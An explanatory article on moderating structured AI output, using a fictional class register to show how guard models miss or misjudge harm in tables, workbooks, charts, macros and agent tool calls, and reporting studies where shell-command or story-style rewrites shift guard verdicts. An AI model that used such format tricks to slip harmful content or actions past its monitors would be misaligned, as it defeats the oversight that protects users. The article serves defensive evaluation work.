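# Moderating structured AI output: tables, code, charts and files

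## What output moderation checks and why format matters

Output moderation means checking what an AI model has produced, before or while the user receives it, against a policy on harmful content. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, and a model can also produce something harmful that nobody asked for. Many services therefore run a second system to check the model's output, and most of these systems read text. Models now also write tables, spreadsheets, programs, charts and web pages, and the arrangement of this structured output itself carries meaning or has an effect. The user may see something quite different from the characters the model wrote.

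### From reply to verdict

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for an attendance register. The service passes the chatbot's reply to a guard model, which is a language model trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the guard's task as labelling the user's prompt and the model's response as harmful or unharmful, and labelling whether the model refused. The guard in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) also rates the user's input and the assistant's response separately, then lists the categories of harm that apply.

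Other checks receive only the response, without the user's prompt. *ForeSight* (2026) includes an instruction for one such classifier, which must answer with a single 0 or 1. In borderline cases, it should answer 1 only if the response materially enables concrete harm.

The first guard models date from 2023, when Meta released Llama Guard, which had 7 billion parameters. *TRACE* (2026) lists about 14,000 training examples for Llama Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard model that also explains its verdicts and accepts user-defined risk categories.

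A guard that answers in one word can also provide a score. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (roughly, its first word), and *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from the probability the model gives that token. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which text is flagged. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses, so a response needs a higher score to be flagged. Users of a commercial service may not know the threshold. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, along with a flag, but *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that the rule for turning scores into flags is internal to the service.

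The application decides whether to release a flagged reply, replace it with a placeholder message or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to that service, tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, partly because a refusal that discusses harmful content can also trigger a flag. When an application streams a reply to the screen piece by piece, OpenAI's scores arrive only after the reply is complete, and by then the user may have read most of it.

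An example with invented numbers shows how to judge such a guard. Of 10,000 replies, 100 are harmful, and the guard sorts them as follows.

| | Guard flags | Guard lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. Here it flags 90 out of 100, or 90%, and misses the other 10. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Harmless replies still make up 198 of the 288 flagged replies, because they are so much more common than harmful ones. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because a guard that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, while the guard in the table is right 97.9% of the time. Google warns against using accuracy for this reason when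 one class is rare.

Recall and the false-positive rate rise and fall together. If the service raises the threshold, the guard flags fewer replies of both kinds, perhaps 75 harmful and 99 harmless, which gives a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* adds that the intuitive threshold of 0.5 is a poor choice when one kind of error is worse than the other. Which error is worse depends on the product. OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* gives the example of a creative-writing platform, which might set a higher threshold for sensitive topics and accept that some questionable text gets through.

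A guard's operating point is its recall together with its false-positive rate. Neither number is very informative alone, since a guard that flagged every reply would have perfect recall. *ExpGuard* (2026) therefore reports each guard's recall at fixed false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. The operating point also depends on the material used to test the guard. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found that changing only the format moved the operating point of several guards that judge the actions of software agents.

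### A class register, in source form and rendered form

Suppose the model answers the teacher with a workbook containing the register of a fictional class, 7B. One sheet lists the pupils, with columns for days absent, "Allergic to" and "Good at". In the row for a boy named Daniel Roe, the "Good at" cell contains "Nothing". In a bar chart of days absent below the grid, Daniel has the shortest bar, but according to the caption he missed more school than anyone else. A cell labelled "Term dates" links to an outside address. A note on another cell calls Daniel a dimwit, and a macro (a small program inside the workbook) called UpdateTotals adds one day to his absences every time it runs.

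The teacher sees a grid, a chart and a link. This is the rendered form, which is what the user sees or gets after software has laid out, drawn, calculated or run the source. The source form is the characters the model writes, and for a workbook these look nothing like a grid. Microsoft's *Structure of a SpreadsheetML document* describes the common workbook format as a zip package of XML files (XML is a markup language of nested tags), with one file per worksheet and other parts for things like tables and charts. A cell with a formula stores the formula's text. Another part, the shared string table, stores each distinct piece of text once for the whole workbook.

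That last detail matters for Daniel because several of his classmates presumably have "Nothing" under "Allergic to". If the file keeps its text in the shared table, the word appears there once, and the harmless cells and the unkind one all use the same entry. A guard that read the string table from top to bottom would find a list of names and ordinary words. The model may also write a short program that builds the file instead of writing the XML itself. That adds another layer between the model's output and the teacher's screen, and the service has to decide which layers to check.

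Drawings show a similar gap. Models can write pictures as code in SVG, a markup language for shapes, as *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes. Most of the elements in an SVG file are low-level drawing instructions, and W3C's *SVG Accessibility API Mappings* notes that screen readers and similar tools can get meaning from them only if the author adds a text description. A text guard has much the same limitation, so it can miss a rude gesture drawn with curves because the code contains no rude words.

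### Where harm can sit

Harm in structured output can come from five places: words visible in the source, meaning that depends on layout, a picture drawn from markup, a program's behaviour, or an outside address or command that takes effect when someone opens the output. The register includes an example of each.

The note that calls Daniel a dimwit is an example of words visible in the source. An ordinary text guard can catch it if the service extracts cell notes from the file. Programs also contain visible wording, which *Think Before You Code* (2026) places in identifiers (the names that a programmer gives to variables and functions), strings of text and comments. Even for visible words, a guard needs more than a list of bad words. Such a list can cause false alarms, which *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) explains with the example of programmers who "kill"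 a process when they end it. It can also miss a polite reply that gives detailed instructions for a crime.

The word "Nothing" in Daniel's row is an insult only because it sits under the header "Good at". Screen readers have a similar problem with tables because they announce one cell at a time. Texas Tech University asks authors to mark up their tables so that the software announces "Price: 500" and listeners don't have to memorise the order of the columns. A text guard also needs the header and the cell together. It can catch the insult if its input is something like "Daniel Roe, Good at: Nothing", but it has a much poorer chance if the header is three hundred rows further up. W3C's *Tables Tutorial* warns that table markup tends to get lost in conversion from one format to another, which often breaks the link between header and cell. Checking an image of the table could also work, if the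 header and the row fit into the same image.

The chart is drawn from markup, and its caption appears in the source as a plain sentence. The sentence looks unremarkable on its own, since some student in the class did miss the most school. It is false only when compared with the bars, which the source stores as references to a range of cells. To catch the error, a check would have to look at the drawn chart together with its caption, or compute the ranking from the data and compare the two. It would also have to be designed to detect false statements, and many guards are not. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 moderation systems, states that such systems are meant to classify harmful intent and type of content, and that auditing factual accuracy is outside their task. A guard that passes the false caption may therefore be working as its developers intended.

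A moderation service can also miss abuse in the rendered picture. OpenAI's service accepts images, but it scores harassment and hate only in text. If the chart had the word "dimwit" on it and an application submitted only the image, the harassment score would be 0. A developer could easily mistake that for a clean result, even though the service had not checked for harassment.

The macro is harmful because of what it does. A check on wording would find nothing, since the macro's name is bland and it contains no insulting string. Each of its perhaps four lines could appear in an honest register, but together they falsify a boy's record. A guard that can interpret code might detect this from the text of the macro. Other checks analyse the program's structure, or run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no damage) to see what it changes.

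The "Term dates" link points to an outside address. Any harm would come from whatever it leads to, which could be the school calendar today and something else next week. A guard that reads the source gets only the characters of the address. Useful checks would look up the address, visit it from an isolated machine, or strip outside links from generated files. Workbooks can also hold other outside connections and active content. Microsoft's *2.1.7.61 Workbook*, part of the specification of its binary workbook format, lists external links, external data connections and a project in VBA (the macro language of Microsoft Office) among the permitted parts. Whether any of these acts as soon as the file opens or only after a click depends on the part and on the settings of the program that opens it.

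These places overlap. A macro can write an insult into a cell, and a link can fetch a picture. They are still worth separating because a service can be well protected in one and have no check in another.

### What the user asked for

The teacher in the example wanted a plain register. If the workbook contains an insult, that is an ordinary failure, because the user asked for nothing harmful and the model made a mistake or copied something bad from its material. A second user might openly request harmful content, such as "add a column that makes fun of Daniel". A third might deliberately disguise the harmful content by wording the request or choosing the answer's format so that the check misses it.

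These distinctions are not always clear. The annotation guide in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reserves the label "benign" for requests with no reasonable malicious interpretation and has a separate label for ambiguous requests, which would probably apply to "make the register funny". A harmless request can also draw a reply that the guard flags. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a detailed description of a scene from a violent film, and the check passes the request but flags the answer. Whether that flag is correct or a false alarm depends on the service's policy.

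A recall figure from one of these situations is not a reliable guide to recall in another. In ordinary use, harmful items are rare and the request gives the guard no hint of them, so false alarms on harmless output matter a lot. When a request openly asks for harmful content, a guard that receives both request and reply may do well mainly because of the request. With disguise, someone is actively searching for cases the check misses, so good recall on past disguises is weak evidence of recall on new ones.

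Waibl and colleagues keep open and disguised requests in separate datasets, and systems rank differently on each. Specialised guards detect openly harmful content as well as the best general-purpose models and run faster, but the general-purpose models mostly detect more of the disguised requests. The disguises in that dataset are in the users' requests, so the result concerns checks on input and may not hold for disguised output. Many published scores combine open and disguised cases. For example, Liu and colleagues use five test sets for judging responses, only two of which include prompts with deliberate attacks, and their headline figure is a weighted average over all five.

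Most people who ask for a spreadsheet just want a spreadsheet, but an unusual format is easy to mistake for a trick. A service can learn something about attackers from a test in which they hide harmful text in tables, but very little about how often its guard would misjudge a harmless table, such as a class register.

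## Whether a verdict survives a change of format

A guard should give the same verdict on the same content whether the content arrives as a sentence, a list or a command. This property is called format invariance, and ordinary accuracy scores can't show whether a guard has it. If a guard judges 95% of essays correctly but only 80% of tables, the gap may be due to harder cases in the tables rather than the format.

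### The paired test

To separate the effect of format from the difficulty of the item, a tester can take each item with a known label, rewrite it in another format without changing what it says or does, and compare the guard's verdicts on the two versions. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes.

Some of those flips have nothing to do with format. Hosted models sometimes answer differently when they receive identical input, and one extra space can change how a model splits text into tokens. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger added a single space to the end of an agent's action, a guard called TS-Guard changed 3.4% of its verdicts on one test set. A tester therefore needs a placebo, a meaningless edit that measures this background noise. Subtracting the placebo's flips gives the adjusted flip rate:

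$$F_{\text{adj}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[g(T(x_i)) \neq g(x_i)\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[g(P(x_i)) \neq g(x_i)\right]$$

Here $g(x_i)$ is the guard's verdict on item $i$, $N$ is the number of items, $T$ is the change of format and $P$ is the placebo edit. The bold 1 equals one when the two verdicts differ and zero otherwise. In one of the tests below, TS-Guard changed 19.4% of its verdicts under a new format and 3.8% under the matching placebo, so its adjusted flip rate is 15.6 percentage points.

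The adjusted flip rate doesn't show the direction of the change. If a guard starts flagging twenty harmless items and stops flagging twenty others, it has made forty flips, but its false-positive rate is the same. So the tester also has to report the changes in recall and the false-positive rate. A guard can also be invariant but inaccurate, since one that flags everything never changes its verdict.

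A comparison of formats also has to keep the guard's instructions fixed. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one model twelve versions of its instructions for judging replies, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the replies never changed. Comparing two formats under different instructions would therefore be nearly useless, because the instructions alone could account for any difference in verdicts.

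### One action in four forms

Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran this test on guards that check each action an agent (a model that acts through software tools) proposes before it runs. The test items came from TS-Bench, a collection of single agent steps with safety labels that *ToolSafe* (2026) introduced along with TS-Guard.

In TS-Bench, each action names a tool and lists its inputs in JSON, a plain-text notation for named values. Coding agents often do the same things by writing Python or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Suppose the teacher's assistant from the earlier example wants to correct Daniel's absences. It could write the action in any of these forms:

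- **JSON:** `set_cell` with the input `{"pupil": "Daniel Roe", "column": "Absent", "value": 3}`
- **Python:** `set_cell(pupil='Daniel Roe', column='Absent', value=3)`
- **Shell:** `set_cell --pupil 'Daniel Roe' --column Absent --value 3`
- **Prose:** "I will now put 3 in the Absent column for Daniel Roe."

The Python and shell versions pass the whole command as a string to a general-purpose tool for running code. The user's request, the task history and the label stay the same.

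A short program, with no model involved, wrote the Python and shell versions. It then parsed each one back and accepted it only if the recovered tool and inputs matched the original exactly. The program could convert the inputs of 6,764 of the 7,182 steps in the collection, and all of those passed. Writing the prose versions required a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A second model recovered the exact original call from 1,745 of the 1,921 sentences, and a third reviewed the doubtful cases in place of a human, so the evidence that content stayed fixed is a little weaker for prose.

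The main results cover two parts of the collection. In the AgentDojo part, 352 of the 1,220 steps are unsafe, typically because someone has planted instructions in material the agent reads. In the AgentHarm part, the user asks for something harmful, and 512 of the 718 steps are unsafe.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger used two placebos. One was the extra space. The other left the action unchanged but added the Python tool to the agent's list of tools, because the rewritten actions also add a tool. That change alone raised the recall of one guard, Llama 4 Maverick, by 3.7 points on AgentDojo.

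Their results cover eleven guards: five specialised agent guards, five general-purpose models, and a second run of one of the general-purpose models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, without the user's request. The table gives the results for the ten distinct models when AgentDojo actions changed from JSON to the shell form.

| Guard | Adjusted flips (points) | False-positive rate on JSON | Change under shell (points) | New misses, of 352 unsafe steps | New false alarms, of 868 harmless steps |
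|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 43.1 | 16% | +47.1 | 3 | 411 |
| AgentDoG | 18.8 | 63% | +29.8 | 0 | 259 |
| ShieldAgent | 22.5 | 40% | +26.8 | 0 | 268 |
| TS-Guard | 15.6 | 8% | +21.2 | 3 | 196 |
| StepGuard | 1.1 | 4% | +0.3 | 1 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.6 | 8% | +2.5 | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.6 | 28% | +1.5 | 9 | 36 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.8 | 34% | +1.2 | 1 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 1% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
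| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.2 | 35% | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

False positive rates rose by 21 to 47 points for four of the five specialised guards. Together, those four blocked 1,134 harmless steps that they had previously allowed, but missed only six unsafe steps that they had previously caught.

TS-Guard is the clearest case because it was accurate on JSON, where it blocked 7.8% of the 868 harmless steps, or about 68. In the shell form it blocked 29%, or about 252. It blocked 196 new steps and released about a dozen it had blocked before. Its recall also rose, from about 88% to about 95%. On these figures, harmless steps made up roughly 18% of everything it blocked on JSON and 43% in the shell form. If false alarms occurred at random, a harmless task with four tool calls would trigger at least one 28% of the time with JSON and 75% of the time with shell commands. In practice they probably cluster in certain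 tasks, so the real figures would be lower, but an agent behind this guard would still often get stuck.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that TS-Guard became worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, and not merely more cautious, because its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe steps and on unsafe steps) fell from 0.903 to 0.829. But a badly placed threshold can also reduce balanced accuracy, and recall and false positives rose together, as they would if someone had lowered the threshold. Measuring recall at several thresholds would distinguish the two explanations. A service could fix a shifted threshold by resetting it for shell commands, but it would need a better guard if TS-Guard had become worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

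The shell form hurt TS-Guard on other benchmarks too. On AgentHarm, its false-positive rate rose by 12.6 points and its recall stayed the same. On 4,826 steps from Agent Security Bench, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger call TS-Guard's home benchmark, the false-positive rate rose by 37.8 points. The Python form had a much smaller effect, 5.3 points on AgentDojo.

The count of four guards out of five needs a caveat because three of the five, Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, are designed to judge whole tasks or plans. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt them to single steps, and all three did poorly even on JSON. Only TS-Guard and StepGuard check single steps by design, and the change of format affected only one of them.

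The general-purpose models' verdicts changed little with format. Error rates for the two frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, moved by at most 3.4 points under the Python or shell form. Gemini changed no verdicts on AgentDojo, but the sign of harm there is usually in the history, and a guard can spot a planted instruction without understanding the action. AgentHarm is a harder test because the harm is in the action itself. Gemini's adjusted flip rate there was only 0.3 points, although it newly blocked eight harmless steps. Qwen 3.8 27B was about as stable as Gemini, but it blocked 35% of harmless AgentDojo steps in every form.

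Prose had the smallest effect, and every guard that could accept it stayed within three points of the placebo. Four of the specialised guards, including StepGuard, take a parsed tool name and inputs, so they rejected prose without judging it. StepGuard's stability is therefore known only for the formats it accepts.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also removed the agent's written reasoning and left the action in JSON. This changes the content rather than the format, but it gives a useful comparison for the format results. On AgentDojo, removing the reasoning affected the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 4 Maverick more than switching to the shell form did. It produced 3.4 points of adjusted flips in Sonnet, against 0.6 for the shell form, and 8.7 points in Maverick, against 2.6.

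All these guards decide whether an agent should take an action. A guard that checks for harmful text has a different task, and it may be more prone to missing unsafe content than to raising false alarms. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a text-moderation guard, on the AgentDojo steps in JSON. It caught none of the unsafe steps, and its accuracy of 71.1% is what a guard would get by passing every step. Such a guard isn't trained to find hijacked tool calls, so this isn't a fair measure of its quality, but it does mean that the false alarms in the table are a poor guide to how a text guard would behave.

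### Harmful replies in other styles

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, ran a similar test on harmful text. They started with 100 model replies, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful, and had another model rewrite each one as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time. To human readers, at least, the rewrites were therefore about as harmful as the original replies.

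They ran four guards from 2024 on every version. This table converts their miss rates into numbers of harmful replies missed out of 50.

| Guard | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

In the story style, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 harmful replies instead of 6, raising its miss rate by 0.24. ShieldGemma and WildGuard also missed more, and all three wrongly flagged fewer harmless stories. Llama Guard 3 instead wrongly flagged three more. Bullet points improved every guard's accuracy, but only by one or two replies in 100, which could easily be chance.

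Three of these four guards became more lenient when the format changed, while TS-Guard and its neighbours became stricter. So a service can't assume that an unfamiliar format will make its guard more lenient, or that it will make it stricter.

The experiment has no control for rewording itself. A model rewrote every reply, and some verdicts might have changed after any rewording, even one that kept the original style. Rewording alone probably doesn't explain the increase from 6 misses to 18, but it may explain the smaller differences. Turning a reply into a story also changes much more than layout, because it adds characters, changes the vocabulary and often changes the length, and the effects of length need separate tests. The bullet list comes closest to changing only the arrangement, and it made almost no difference. The result is good evidence that style could mislead guards of that generation,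 but weak evidence about the effect of structure. Newer guards may behave differently.

### Skill with structured data, or better training

Demirkiran and Ernstberger cite an earlier finding that might explain why some guards are more stable than others. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guardrails on more than 1,000 records of agents at work, most of them dense with JSON. They found that the models' scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with results on a test of spotting false statements in text written from structured data, 0.63 with a coding test, and only 0.05 with a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). They infer that a guard has to parse the structure before it can judge the content.

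This would account for the stability of the frontier models, which were presumably trained on a great deal of code. We can infer little from it about the five specialised guards, because none was among the seven guardrails Chen and colleagues tested, and nobody has reported their scores on the structured-data test. Chen and colleagues also never wrote the same action in two formats. A guard could read JSON well and still treat a shell command differently.

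Part of the correlation may also come from the choice of test items. Several of the twelve risks in *TraceSafe* are faults of structure, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist or an input that nobody asked for, and a model that reads JSON well will find more of those. Scores were also low when the models had to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The best balanced accuracy was 62.8%, and guessing would give 50%. One model, Qwen3-14B, reached 83.6% when it had to choose among four broad kinds of risk and "benign", so the form of the question mattered a lot.

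StepGuard's training offers a more specific explanation. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to generate agent tasks that each contain one risky step. They kept everything before that step fixed and generated separate continuations in which the agent takes the unsafe action, refuses, or finds a safe alternative. Since the history is identical, a guard can't learn the label from it and has to look at the action. They also generated harmless tasks with the same tools, so that the presence of a tool would not be a warning sign by itself. Adding these tasks raised StepGuard's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 69.2 to 75.2 on the AgentHarm steps.

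In the shell form, every action goes through a single tool called `execute_bash`. If shell tools appeared mostly in unsafe examples in a guard's training data, the guard may block harmless commands because they use one. The placebo in *ToolRosetta* added the Python tool to the list, not the shell tool, so it doesn't rule this out. Some of TS-Guard's 15.6 points could therefore come from the word "bash" rather than from how the command is written.

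But StepGuard's training differs in two other ways that could produce the same result. First, its data includes a tool called `shell_command`, with an authorised use for each unsafe one. StepGuard may cope with shell commands because it has seen harmless ones, in which case it might do worse with some other unfamiliar notation. Second, Zheng and colleagues trained it directly against false alarms, the error that the shell form caused in the other guards. After the first stage of training, it judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The second stage gave more weight to whichever group had the lower accuracy, and the figures changed to 86.4% for unsafe examples and 78.4% for safe ones.

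Size and starting model seem less important. The version of AgentDoG that Zheng and colleagues tested matches StepGuard on both, with 4 billion parameters and the same Qwen starting model, yet its false positives rose by nearly 30 points. General instability in the verdicts doesn't explain the pattern either. In a stability test by Zheng and colleagues, TS-Guard changed its verdict about twelve times as often on unsafe examples as on safe ones, but under the shell form, most of the changes were on safe steps.

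To separate these explanations, someone could retrain StepGuard without the shell examples, then without the matched continuations, and test each version on every form it accepts. In a similar experiment with a different purpose, Zheng and colleagues removed 186 of 3,000 training examples because their tools closely resembled those in the benchmarks, and found that average accuracy did not fall. Until someone runs the format experiment, StepGuard's training is the better of the two explanations, but the evidence for it comes from a single stable guard. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the property that matters.

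### Restoring one standard form

Until guards are format-invariant, a service can convert each action into a canonical form, one standard way of writing it, before the guard judges it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a parser of about forty lines that reads the Python or shell string, recovers the tool and its inputs, and rebuilds the original JSON. The guard then receives the same input as before and gives the same verdict, apart from random variation, so the 21 to 47 points of extra false positives disappear.

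This had to work, because the test strings came from a reversible rule and the parser reverses it. Real agents write programs that no such rule produced. The teacher's assistant might write a loop that goes through the register and corrects the absences of every pupil who meets some condition:

```python
for pupil in register:
    if pupil.absent > pupil.confirmed:
        set_cell(pupil.name, "Absent", pupil.confirmed)
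```

This program has no single call to restore, because the number of calls depends on the register and their inputs don't exist until the program runs. A service could work them out by running the program on a copy of the register, but that is a different check and takes more computing. Other programs define their own functions, download data or start further programs. Computability theory also shows that no procedure can determine from the text of every possible program what it will do. Demirkiran and Ernstberger accordingly say that their parser is no defence against arbitrary code written by an agent.

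The parser can still handle the simple cases, and a service might see many of them. The service then needs a rule for everything the parser can't convert, such as blocking it or passing it to a slower check. It also needs a way to catch wrong conversions. If the parser rebuilds a harmless call from a command that does something else, the guard will approve the harmless call and the real command will run unchecked. Demirkiran and Ernstberger could compare each result with the original action, but a live service has only the agent's string. It can turn the canonical form back into a command and compare that with what the agent wrote, although harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks would then cause mismatches. The command may also lack information that the original action contained. A shell command doesn't record whether the 3 in Daniel's row is a number or text, and in a spreadsheet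 that can change a total.

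## Tables, spreadsheets and long documents read as text

A text guard takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so software must first flatten a table into text, a step called linearisation. Tables have no single standard form as text, and the format used affects how close each value is to its label.

### From grid to sequence

Here are two rows from the register of class 7B.

| Pupil | Absent | Allergic to | Good at |
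|---|---|---|---|
| Amira Khan | 5 | Nothing | Chess |
| Daniel Roe | 3 | Pollen | Nothing |

Linearisation usually goes row by row. The software starts at the top left, writes each value followed by a separator, and begins a new line when the row ends. With commas as separators, the result is CSV (comma-separated values):

```
Pupil,Absent,Allergic to,Good at
Amira Khan,5,Nothing,Chess
Daniel Roe,3,Pollen,Nothing
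```

The guard's tokeniser then splits this text into tokens, which the guard receives in the same order. Daniel's line doesn't include the label "Good at", so to find the insult, the guard has to match "Nothing", the fourth entry in his line, with "Good at", the fourth label in the top line. In Amira's line, "Nothing" is the third entry, so it refers to allergies.

Daniel's row looks like this in three other common formats:

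- **Markdown:** `| Daniel Roe | 3 | Pollen | Nothing |`
- **HTML:** `<tr><td>Daniel Roe</td><td>3</td><td>Pollen</td><td>Nothing</td></tr>`
- **JSON record:** `{"Pupil": "Daniel Roe", "Absent": 3, "Allergic to": "Pollen", "Good at": "Nothing"}`

Markdown, which chatbots usually use to write tables, puts a line of hyphens under the header, so a reader can tell which line holds the labels. HTML has a separate tag for header cells and can also record that one cell spans several columns or rows. In Markdown, HTML and CSV, each label appears once at the top, while a JSON record repeats the label beside every value. JSON can also store a table by column, as *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) describes, but then Daniel's name and his "Nothing" are in different lists.

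*LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) compares what several formats can express and how many tokens they need. *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications tables, gives token counts for formats including JSON. The two studies use tables of different sizes, so the counts are comparable only within a column.

| Format | Labels | Merged cells | Tokens per table, Kim and colleagues | Tokens per table, *TeleTables* |
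|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | First line, unmarked | No | 149 | – |
| Markdown | Marked header line | No | 217 | 707 |
| HTML | Tagged header cells | Yes | 392 | 1,224 |
| JSON records | Beside every value | Only if the software copies the value | – | 893 |

The format of a small table hardly affects how well large models answer questions about it. Kim and colleagues tested five models on 1,089 synthetic tables. The models gave exactly the right answer 80.8% of the time with CSV, 81.0% with Markdown and 81.2% with HTML, even though CSV and Markdown can't express the merged cells that many of these tables contain. But the tables averaged only about 4 to 16 rows, depending on their complexity, and Kim and colleagues kept only questions that two smaller models had already answered correctly. On real tables with nested headers, accuracy was just 29.5% with HTML and within a percentage point of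 that with two other formats. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) also found modest differences between formats, with 7 of 11 agents doing better with HTML than with Markdown.

### Getting the text out of a workbook

Before a workbook's cells can be linearised, an extractor has to get them out of the file. According to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), the extractor has to decide which parts of the file to read, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and in what order to write the result. Li examined ten widely used extractors for Office files and found 31 places in the file formats where the text from at least one of them differed from what a person sees. In 19, an extractor included text that the person can't see, and in the other 12 it dropped visible text. Li studied files that people give to models, but a guard that reads a model's workbook through the same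 extractors would presumably have the same gaps.

Formulas are a particular problem in generated files. Suppose the register has a column of comments that depend on absences, and Daniel's cell contains `=IF(B3<5, "Good attendance", "Must try harder")`. The teacher sees only "Good attendance". Models often build workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them. *CUA-Gym* (2026) explains that openpyxl returns the formula's text by default. It can return a result only if Excel or a similar program has opened the file and stored one. A newly generated workbook has no stored results, so a guard that reads values will get empty cells where the teacher will see comments. If the guard reads formulas instead, it will get both comments with no indication of which one applies to Daniel. Even a stored result may be out of date, which *Beyond the Editing Canvas*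 (2026) lists among the mismatches between extracted text and the visible document.

The service can fix this by opening the file in a spreadsheet program, recalculating it and saving it before extraction. It should do so on an isolated machine, because some formulas contact outside addresses. It then has to read the file twice, because openpyxl returns either the formulas or the values.

Merged cells cause a loss that is harder to notice. Openpyxl returns a merged block's value only for its top left cell, and *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), which tests models on financial workbooks, writes the other cells as empty fields. If the register merges "Good at" across two columns, one for schoolwork and one for sport, the extracted text has no label for the sport column. A "Nothing" in that column would then look harmless, even directly below the header. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction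 for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests copying the merged value into every cell in the block, which would restore the label.

A moderation service needs a policy for notes and hidden sheets. Li proposes a tool that uses the file's markup to work out what a person would see and passes only that to the model. This makes sense for a model that answers questions about a document, but a moderation service has a reason to read more, because the teacher can unhide a sheet with a few clicks and can read a note by pointing at its cell. The service could pass the hidden text to the guard, tagged as hidden, and set in its policy how much weight to give that text. Notes need special attention because the file stores them apart from the cells, so an extractor can easily skip them.

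Plain text also loses colour. If the register shows some names in red and a key explains that red means "lazy", the extracted text will contain the key and all the names but won't show which names are red. Charts in the workbook have a similar problem, so colours and charts both need to be checked in rendered form.

### A header 24,000 tokens away

Suppose the register covers the whole school, with 400 pupils and 12 columns. If each cell takes 5 tokens including its separator, a row takes 60 tokens, and row 400 comes about 24,000 tokens after the header. Many classifiers read only a short piece of text at a time. If the service cuts the table into pieces of eight rows, or 480 tokens, only the first of the 50 pieces contains any labels. The last piece contains names, numbers and the word "Nothing".

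Repeating the header at the top of every piece restores the link. The header also has 12 cells and takes 60 tokens, so it adds 60/480, or 12.5%, to the text. If the header has $h$ tokens, each row has $r$ tokens and each piece has $k$ rows, the overhead is

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{h}{k\,r}$$

When the header is as long as a row, this is $1/k$, so four rows per piece would add 25% and twenty would add 5%. The service has to cut between rows, because a cut within a row would separate Daniel's name from the information about him.

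JSON records cost much more in this example, because every value gets its own 5-token label.

| Layout of the 400 rows | Tokens of data | Tokens of labels | Greatest distance from label to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV with one header | 24,000 | 60 | About 24,000 tokens |
| CSV with a header every 8 rows | 24,000 | 3,000 | About 480 tokens |
| JSON records | 24,000 | 24,000 | Next to each other |

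The JSON figure leaves out brackets and quotation marks. In practice, the difference depends on how long the labels are relative to the values. In *TeleTables*, JSON took only 26% more tokens than Markdown. A service could also label just the columns that hold free text. If the register has three such columns, the labels add 15 tokens to each 60-token row, or 25%.

### Whether models can match a value to its column

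A model with a long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) could read all 24,000 tokens together. The input would then include the header, but the model would still have to match it to the right value. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, using synthetic tables of 256 cells. They wrote each table once row by row, with a single header, and once column by column, with each label in front of its values. Three small models then had to use one value to find its row and return that row's value in another named column.

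The row-by-row version was 42 to 54 points more accurate on tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, while the column-by-column version was 35 to 59 points more accurate on tables with 4 rows and 64 columns. The errors explain these differences. When one model read the wide tables row by row, it chose a cell from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time. A guard making this kind of error could find Daniel's row but read his "Nothing" as an answer about allergies.

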